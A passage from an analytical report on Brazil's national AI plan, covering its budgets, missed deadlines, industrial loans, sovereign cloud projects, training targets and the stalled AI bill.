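Action 5 was supposed to produce accelerators, the specialised chips that do most of the calculations in AI, by July 2026. A year later, Brazil was to have two full racks of computer nodes, the linked machines that make up a supercomputer. FNDCT grants were to provide only R$125 million of the R$765 million, and the rest depended on loans, companies and international bodies.

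The August 2026 announcement shows how unrealistic the schedule was. The Instituto Eldorado, a research institute in Campinas, will work with partners in Barcelona on chips based on RISC-V. RISC-V is an open standard for the basic instructions that a processor carries out, and designers can use it without paying a licence fee. Vilela reports an estimate of 10 to 15 years of development, compared with the 24 months in the 2024 proposal. An open standard only helps with design, so Brazil would still need a factory able to make advanced chips.

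Action 8 covers the layers of software between the chips and applications. A complete national stack was due by July 2025. In August 2026, RNP and its partners were still planning to develop it, and FACC was asking bidders for the supercomputer to help.

Action 9 is meant to pay for curated Brazilian datasets and for models trained on them, to reduce dependence on foreign systems and better reflect the country's diversity. Brazil already had BERTimbau, a Portuguese language model from NeuralMind, and Maritalk, a chatbot from Maritaca AI, both of which the council's proposal mentions. The planned Portuguese-language model was to be "robust", but the council did not define the word or set a test for it.

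That model was also due by July 2025. A month after the deadline, Valadares reported that the work was still waiting for the FNDCT's investment plan. A year later, the national model was still only a planned product of the Rio project. If its developers wait for the new computers there, they cannot finish before the second half of 2027, which would be at least two years late.

The delay also changes the case for the model, because leading foreign models already write fluent Portuguese. The main reasons to spend R$1.1 billion on a national one would now be better knowledge of Brazil or public control over the data and the model.

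### Axis 4: support for business

Axis 4 has nine actions, with very different budgets.

| Action | Budget | Target in the 2024 proposal |
|---|---|---|
| 41. Data centres | R$2.3 billion | Set by BNDES and Finep |
| 42. Research projects with companies | R$667 million | 20% more projects a year; from 15 to 35 research units by 2026 |
| 43. Start-up fund | R$400 million | Set by BNDES and Finep |
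| 44. Small businesses | R$305 million | Pilot projects in 3 states |
| 45. Researchers in companies | R$100 million | 1,200 grants by 2026 |
| 46. Keeping skilled staff | R$600 million | 1,000 professionals by 2026 |
| 47. National AI centre for industry | R$260 million | Opening in 18 months |
| 48. Industrial AI projects | R$9.1 billion | At least 500 projects by 2028 |
| 49. Productivity of smaller manufacturers | R$28 million | Digital infrastructure in 1 year |

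Action 42 runs through Embrapii, an organisation that shares the cost of industrial research between companies, public funds and accredited research units. Action 46 tops up the salaries of AI specialists so that they do not leave for jobs abroad. Its R$600 million budget works out to R$600,000 per person, compared with about R$83,000 for each grant under Action 45 to place a researcher with a master's degree or doctorate in a company. The FNDCT was to provide only R$120 million of the Action 46 budget, and companies most of the rest.

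Three of these actions have targets due at the end of 2026, and the industry centre was due to open by January of that year. It is unclear whether any of the four has met its target. Both results that MCTI named in its November 2025 progress count belong to Axis 1.

The data-centre loans have no published target, only a preference for renewable energy and for the North and Northeast. According to MCTI, Brazil had 168 data centres, the 13th-highest number in the world, compared with more than 5,000 in the United States. The plan is to build more and to strengthen the Brazilian companies that make data-centre equipment.

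Those two aims can conflict. MCTI writes that local manufacturers face a tax disadvantage against foreign competitors, especially from Southeast Asia, and that the industry ministry was reviewing import taxes, exemptions and the local-production rules for large servers. Higher import taxes would protect the manufacturers but also make data centres more expensive to build. The 2025 edition does not explain how the government would balance the two.

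### What 500 loans would show

Action 48 makes up about 40% of the PBIA's R$23.03 billion and two-thirds of Axis 4. It directs credit from two existing programmes, Plano Mais Produção and Mais Inovação, to industrial AI projects that serve the six missions of Nova Indústria Brasil. Its success will therefore have a large effect on how much of the plan's money reaches recipients.

Meeting the target of 500 projects would show that BNDES and Finep had found enough companies willing to borrow. It would be much weaker evidence that Brazilian industry had adopted AI. A company can take out a loan, try a system and abandon it, or borrow cheaply for something it would have bought anyway. A large factory project might also count in full even if AI is a small part of it.

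Spread evenly over 500 projects, R$9.1 billion comes to R$18.2 million each, which is more than most small companies could borrow. The banks could reach 500 projects with much smaller loans and leave most of the money unused, or lend all of it to a few dozen large firms and miss the project target.

A better measure would be the share of Brazilian companies that use AI, which MCTI already reports. It is only 13%, with particular difficulties in agriculture and manufacturing. The council could have set a target for raising that share, ideally with separate figures for small firms and for companies that received loans.

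It is also unclear how much the banks have lent. MCTI's progress count gives the number of actions under way, not the value of loans, and the April 2025 funding table shows only planned amounts. Without figures for approvals and payments, readers cannot tell whether the plan's largest item is on track.

### The dispute over sovereignty

*Brazil's Artificial Intelligence Plan (PBIA) of 2024*, by Johansson Neto, Farias da Costa and Gaspar (2024), examines how far the budget supports "AI sovereignty", a country's ability to understand and develop AI systems while keeping control over them. Using Luca Belli's framework of eight components, they assigned each of the 54 structuring actions to the component they judged closest to the action's main purpose, then added up the budgets.

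| Component | Budget | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms | R$11.3 billion | 46% |
| Data | R$4.8 billion | 20% |
| Computing capacity | R$4.8 billion | 20% |
| Education | R$2.8 billion | 11% |
| Electricity | R$500 million | 2% |
| Cybersecurity | R$185 million | 1% |
| Internet connectivity | None | 0% |
| Regulation | None | 0% |

Johansson Neto and colleagues concluded that the focus on algorithms could not by itself change Brazil's digital dependence, because most of the money for it would probably go to established industries. They also questioned the small sum for cybersecurity. They were less worried about electricity, since Brazil already has plenty of clean power.

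The figures are only a rough guide. They add up to about R$24.4 billion, but the study's total for the structuring actions is R$22.5 billion, so some actions may have been counted twice. The zero for regulation is also odd, because all of Axis 5 deals with regulation and governance.

A bigger problem is that Action 48 supplies R$9.1 billion of the R$11.3 billion for algorithms. Without it, algorithms would have R$2.2 billion, less than education. Action 48 consists of loans for using AI in industry. The council wanted to favour Brazilian suppliers, but a factory could well spend its loan on a system that runs on foreign models and chips. The study's largest category may therefore contribute the least to sovereignty.

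A more direct objection to the computing spending is that the hardware is still imported. Eviden is French, Huawei is Chinese, and the Macaíba machine will need accelerators that Brazil does not make. Brazil therefore still depends on foreign companies for spare parts and the next generation of chips, and on foreign governments to allow the sales.

The government replies that partnerships and technology transfer will gradually reduce this dependence. Science minister Luciana Santos told Vilela's audience in August 2026 that 60% of Brazil's processing took place abroad and could now happen at home. She also promised training for 5,000 Brazilians in five years. But the objection is about who makes the computers, and a machine in Macaíba can bring processing home without making Brazil any less dependent on imported chips.

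The tender terms partly support the reply. FACC bars the supplier from sending data out of the system or updating the system remotely without permission. FACC will also reject any bid whose system cannot export trained models to run on other suppliers' machines. The supplier must provide 1,200 hours of mentoring a year from its own researchers, not sales or support staff, on subjects such as training language models.

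These conditions would give Brazil real control over its data and models and make it easier to change supplier later. They do less to help Brazil build its own hardware. For example, bidders earn extra points for sharing the designs of older servers, but they don't have to share them. The technical course takes 40 engineers and can run up to four times, so it would train at most 160 of the promised 5,000 people. The rest would have to learn in some other way.

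The government has announced similar goals of technology transfer and joint research for the Rio project, but Vilela reports no comparable conditions for Huawei and iFlytek. The Rio project costs more than the Macaíba machine and includes the national language model, so the terms of its agreement matter at least as much as those for Macaíba.

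## Axes 2, 3 and 5: training, public services and regulation

Axes 2, 3 and 5 account for 32 of the 54 structuring actions but only about R$3.0 billion, or 13%, of the PBIA's budget. The sovereign cloud for government data takes up a third of that amount. More than half of the other 31 actions cost less than R$30 million each.

### Axis 2: education and training

Brazil has a shortage of people with technical training. According to MCTI and CGEE, only 15% of Brazilian graduates have degrees in science, technology, engineering or mathematics, compared with 25% in Chile and 26% in Mexico. They also cite an industry estimate that Brazil would be short of 530,000 information technology professionals between 2021 and 2025. The Conselho Nacional de Ciência e Tecnologia proposed eight actions in response.

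| Action | Budget | Target in the 2024 proposal |
|---|---|---|
| 14. Public understanding of AI | R$100 million | AI Olympiad in 12 months; 85% of Brazilians say they understand AI well in 2 years |
| 15. Teacher-training laboratories | R$19 million | 27 new laboratories, 20 expanded |
| 16. Undergraduate courses | R$183.2 million | 5,000 places in 3 years |
| 17. Scholarships in Brazil | R$194.2 million | Set by the funding agencies |
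| 18. Doctoral scholarships abroad | R$152 million | Set by the funding agencies |
| 19. Professional courses | R$150 million | 100,000 people in 3 years; 500 pilot projects in industry |
| 20. AI for education and work | R$100 million | 30,000 people in 3 years; 20 partnerships |
| 21. Training placements in companies | R$250 million | 20,000 people a year until 2028 |

The annual Olympiad should include public schools from every region. The 85% target is measured by an Ipsos opinion survey and had a deadline of July 2026. It is unclear whether Brazil reached it, or how large a rise the council wanted, because the council gave no starting figure.

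The survey is also a poor test of AI literacy, because it records how well people think they understand AI. Someone who uses a chatbot every day may feel confident without knowing that its answers can contain made-up facts. A good course could lower the percentage by showing people how much they had misunderstood.

The 5,000 university places are due by July 2027. The education ministry is also supposed to make every place in data science and AI courses eligible for Fies, the federal student loan fund. Even if all 5,000 places fill, they would cover less than 1% of the estimated shortage, although that estimate includes all information technology jobs, not just those in AI.

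The plan relies much more on short courses. Actions 19 to 21 would train about 210,000 people by 2028, at an average cost of roughly R$2,400 each, if the company placements run for four full years. Most would learn to use AI rather than build it. Of the 20,000 people a year in Action 21, 15,000 would learn to use AI tools and 5,000 to develop AI systems. The same action would train only 50 chip designers in total, which is very few for a country that wants to design its own AI chips.

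Companies are the main funders of Actions 20 and 21, so R$350 million of the axis depends on their willingness to pay. The government has some influence over this because part of the money comes through a law that gives technology manufacturers tax benefits for investing in research.

Four of the eight structuring measures without funding in 2024 belonged to Axis 2. They included AI courses in technical schools and an online platform for public participation in AI policy. In the main text of the 2025 edition, MCTI and CGEE still include both in Axis 2, but their annex has no action for either.

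### Axis 3: AI inside government

The Ministry of Management and Innovation in Public Services (MGI) funds 14 of the 19 actions in Axis 3, one of them jointly with the president's security office. MGI's digital government secretariat coordinates the Federal Government AI Core, a group that promotes and monitors the use of AI across the administration. The other initial members are MCTI, the national school of public administration and the state technology companies Serpro and Dataprev.

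| Action | Budget | Target in the 2024 proposal |
|---|---|---|
| 22. Government AI platform | R$25 million | Large-scale use by 2026 |
| 23. Selecting and planning projects | R$7.5 million | 25 projects by 2026 |
| 24. Pilot projects | R$15 million | 25 pilots by 2026 |
| 25. Monitoring AI use | R$4 million | A survey every year |
| 26. Staff training | R$7.5 million | 115,000 federal staff by 2026 |
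| 27. Sovereign cloud | R$1 billion | Classified data moved by 2027 |
| 28. Data governance and catalogue | R$6 million | 2,000 datasets by 2027 |
| 29. Data sharing between agencies | R$107 million | R$6 billion saved by 2026 |
| 30. Personalised services | R$26 million | 50 digital services by 2026 |
| 31. Privacy and security | R$41 million | Maturity index up by 0.2 by 2027 |
| 32. Education database | R$258 million | Initial infrastructure by 2026 |
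| 33. Calls for AI solutions | R$100 million | 2 calls and 10 agencies a year |
| 34. AI for cybersecurity | R$72 million | Staff training by 2026, detection tools by 2027 |
| 35. AI for procurement | R$30 million | Routine use, no date |
| 36. Managing education funds | R$16 million | Working system in 24 months |
| 37. Personnel management | R$13 million | 7 projects by 2028 |
| 38. Federal property | R$10 million | 9 projects by 2028 |
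| 39. AI in state companies | R$4 million | List of projects and opportunities, no date |
| 40. Forecasts of extreme weather | R$15 million | Working system in 1 year |

Nine of these actions have a target for 2026. Staff training involves the most people and should reach 20% of federal employees. At Serpro's February 2025 event, MGI's Renan Gaya said that surveys of 250 federal bodies had shown training to be one of the main challenges. But the budget is only R$65 per person, which is enough for an online course but probably not for much practice.

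The government AI platform is a shared system on which agencies can develop and run models. Management minister Esther Dweck said in an interview with Nassif (2026), in *Exclusivo*, that the government uses open models, which it can run on its own computers, and that a Brazilian system chooses the best one for each task. The main developer is CPQD, a telecommunications research centre.

Serpro is also working on a "sovereign AI" platform with the company MeetKai Brasil. The partners expect the platform to bring in R$31.4 million over five years. On 2 December 2026 the Federal Court of Accounts (TCU), which audits federal spending, lifted an order blocking the deal. The court is still investigating a complaint from a competitor, WideLabs, and warned the partners that they go ahead at their own risk (Queiroz, 2026, *TCU libera acordo do Serpro com a MeetKai para IA soberana*).

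Data sharing should save citizens from giving the government documents it already has. Dweck told Nassif that the existing system handled only single queries, such as checking a taxpayer number. MGI now wants to connect whole databases so that it can offer people services before they ask, detect fraud and develop AI with Brazilian data. Progress is slow because many databases are not ready and the ministry has to negotiate with each agency. The target of R$6 billion in savings is one of the few in the plan that measures a benefit, but the council did not explain how to calculate the savings.

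Connecting databases also makes a security failure more damaging. In October 2026 the TCU found that none of 239 federal organisations had fully adopted a set of 56 basic protections against common cyberattacks (Queiroz, 2026, *TCU mantém alerta de alto risco cibernético*). The court saw some improvement since 2024 but still rated the risk as high. AI tools that detect attacks may help, but they can't replace those basic protections.

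The education database, the second-largest action in the axis, should combine the education ministry's records and give researchers access to anonymised data. In the 2025 edition, MCTI and CGEE list its expected impacts as greater privacy, more resilient institutions and more trust in digital services. This looks like a copying error, since the list repeats the impacts of Action 31 almost word for word.

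The weather system has the most ambitious target relative to its budget. It was due by July 2025 and is meant to predict extreme events up to 12 months ahead, building on a climate model from Brazil's space research institute. At that range, a forecast could give the odds of an unusually dry season but not the date of a storm. It is unclear whether the system is in use.

### The sovereign cloud

A cloud service lets an organisation store data and run programs on computers that someone else maintains. In the 2024 proposal, a sovereign cloud is one that only public bodies or state companies manage. The proposal calls for the government to move all data with an official secrecy classification to such a cloud by 2027.

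The project is older than the PBIA. In 2023 MGI ordered that sensitive and classified data be kept out of public clouds and hosted with Brazilian state companies. Serpro launched its Nuvem de Governo ("government cloud") in November 2023 and began operating it in 2025 with technology from Huawei and Google.

The technology is therefore mostly foreign, but Brazilian state companies operate it. Suppliers install their equipment and software in the data centres of Serpro and Dataprev, which provide the service to federal agencies. Dweck told Nassif that Huawei accepted this arrangement readily, which helped the government put pressure on other suppliers. Serpro now runs systems from Amazon Web Services (AWS), Huawei, Google and Oracle. Dataprev also uses AWS equipment and announced services with Oracle in October 2024.

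Critics argue that keeping the servers in Brazil does not give the government full control. Capital Digital's *Soberania digital* reports that the Federal Court of Accounts (TCU) examined the government cloud in 2026 and found weaknesses in sovereignty, governance and continuity of service. AWS Outposts, which the state companies Serpro and Dataprev both use, depends on outside components for some management functions. The court ordered the two companies to plan for at least two data centres in different places for each supplier, so that one failure does not stop a service.

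There is also a legal risk, because the CLOUD Act, a 2018 US law, lets American authorities order companies under US jurisdiction to hand over data they control, even if the data is abroad. The risk became more concrete for Brazil in July 2025, when the United States imposed financial sanctions on Supreme Court justice Alexandre de Moraes, showing that it was willing to use its economic power against a senior Brazilian official. It lifted the sanctions that December.

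Serpro replies that its cloud is subject to Brazilian law and that its partners have no direct access to protected data. This is a good answer if Serpro alone holds the encryption keys and controls the system, because a supplier would then have nothing readable to hand over. It is weaker where the supplier manages part of the system from outside, and it doesn't address the risk that a supplier stops providing updates or support, which applies to Huawei as much as to the American companies. Outsiders can't easily judge these protections because parts of the contracts are confidential.

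The state companies also give agencies access to foreign software. The education fund FNDE used a Serpro contract to buy Foundry, a data platform from the American company Palantir, through AWS's online marketplace. FNDE said in July 2026 that it would begin phasing out Foundry, but in October it signed a new R$65.2 million contract with Serpro for cloud services, software and marketplace access. It is unclear whether Palantir still works for the fund, according to *FNDE anunciou saída da Palantir, mas fechou novo contrato* (Queiroz, 2026).

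In August 2026 the health ministry started transferring SUS data to a national cloud with Serpro, beginning with a national register. The ministry said this would put SUS data under Brazilian law alone for the first time (Laboissière, 2026, *Saúde inicia migração de dados do SUS para nuvem nacional*). That claim is hard to assess without knowing whose technology the cloud uses. The transfer may not count towards the 2027 target, because health records are confidential personal data but not normally classified state information. It is unclear how much classified data the government still has to move.

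### Nuvem Brasileira

In August 2026 the government presented plans for another cloud, Nuvem Brasileira ("Brazilian cloud"), which would supplement the Nuvem de Governo. ABDI (2026), the federal industrial development agency, explains that existing government clouds mainly deal with where data is and who operates the service. The new cloud should also let Brazilian teams develop and maintain the technology, especially the software, without a foreign supplier's permission.

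At the first meeting with potential suppliers, on 3 September, officials said the government would keep buying commercial cloud services and the project would focus on software, according to *Governo troca autossuficiência por controle de dependências na Nuvem Brasileira* (Queiroz, 2026). The planned partnership does not cover buying hardware. Romes Heriberto de Araújo, a software engineering professor, said Brazil would control the operation of the cloud but still import nearly all the equipment, according to *Governo avança na criação da 'nuvem brasileira'* (Strickland and Borges, 2026).

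Serpro will check for hidden dependence by installing a supplier's platform in a laboratory, cutting the international connection and seeing whether functions such as logging in, storage, encryption keys and backups still work. This test should be more reliable than the supplier's documents, which Serpro has found do not always match how a system behaves.

Serpro will also score each platform on 15 criteria. Control of data counts for 30% of the score, operation for 40% and technology for 30%. If the score is a simple weighted average, a platform could score zero on technology and still reach 70%. The minimum score therefore matters, but the government had not set one by September. Officials worried that a high minimum would exclude every supplier and a low one would achieve little.

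ABDI plans to invite partners in January 2027. That leaves less than a year to choose them, build the platform and move data to it before the PBIA's deadline for classified data. The government will almost certainly have to use the existing cloud to meet the target. Cost is another problem. Araújo said a cloud for the whole federal government needs data centres in several regions and would cost billions of reais, compared with R$1 billion for Action 27.

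### Axis 5: guides, studies and advice

Axis 5 pays for research and advice on how to govern AI, but none of its five actions creates a binding rule or a regulator. The dates below are relative to the council's meeting on 29 July 2024.

| Action | Budget | Target in the 2024 proposal |
|---|---|---|
| 50. Guides to responsible AI | R$500,000 | General guide by October 2024, public-sector guide by January 2025 |
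| 51. National Centre for Algorithmic Transparency and Trustworthy AI | R$40 million | Open by November 2024, study of AI risks within 6 months of opening |
| 52. Brazilian AI Observatory (OBIA) | R$11.75 million | Launch by August 2024 |
| 53. Research network on AI governance | R$26 million | In place by July 2025 |
| 54. Network for international debates | R$25 million | In place by July 2025 |

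The justice ministry is responsible for the guides. The transparency centre would study the risks, security and reliability of AI systems, while the observatory would collect data on how Brazil develops and uses AI. One network would support AI governance in Brazil, and the other would help the country take part in international negotiations.

It is unclear which of these bodies are operating or what they have published. In the 2025 edition, MCTI and CGEE still describe the transparency centre as something to create, which suggests that it missed its 120-day deadline. They refer to the observatory's "consolidation", so it may already have existed in some form. But both descriptions closely follow the 2024 text, so MCTI and CGEE may not have updated them.

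Even a working transparency centre would have limited influence, because the plan does not give it the power to inspect a company's AI system or demand documents. It would have to rely on public information and voluntary cooperation. Its research could still help lawmakers and courts, and a future regulator could use its methods.

### The AI bill

General binding rules for AI depend on Bill 2338/2023, which the Senate passed in December 2024 and which then went to the Chamber of Deputies, the lower house. In June 2026 the Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, said that Aguinaldo Ribeiro, the deputy in charge of the bill, was still preparing his report and that a vote depended on agreement with the Senate, according to Correio do Povo's *Motta descarta votar regulamentação da IA nesta semana*. That agreement matters because the bill must return to the Senate if the Chamber changes it.

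The Chamber later postponed the vote until after the October elections, as Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026) reported in July. Ribeiro was still in charge of the bill in late August. It is unclear whether the Chamber has taken up the bill again since the elections.

Brazil has some binding rules that affect AI. Its data protection law covers the personal data that AI systems use, and the electoral court set requirements for AI in the 2026 campaign. But the country is still far from the goal in the 2025 edition, where MCTI and CGEE want other developing countries to adopt Brazil's regulatory model widely.

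### Is 0.4% enough?

Axis 5 receives R$103.25 million, only slightly more than the plan's R$92.5 million loan to the chatbot company Take Blip. Writing a guide or running a research network costs far less than building a supercomputer, so the small budget does not necessarily mean that the government cares much more about promoting AI than about controlling its risks. Industrial loans also make up a large part of the total budget, which lowers Axis 5's share. Its funding equals about 1.2% of the R$8.47 billion that comes from FNDCT grants and the annual budget.

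The budget seems reasonable for the work in the axis. The transparency centre's R$40 million comes to about R$10 million a year over four years, which could pay for a modest research team. It would probably be too little if the centre also had to test many commercial systems or investigate complaints.

Enforcing a law would cost more, because a regulator needs inspectors, lawyers and technical staff. The PBIA has no money for that, so if Congress passes the bill, the government will have to fund enforcement separately. Until then, a larger budget for Axis 5 could pay for more research and advice, but companies would not have to follow it.
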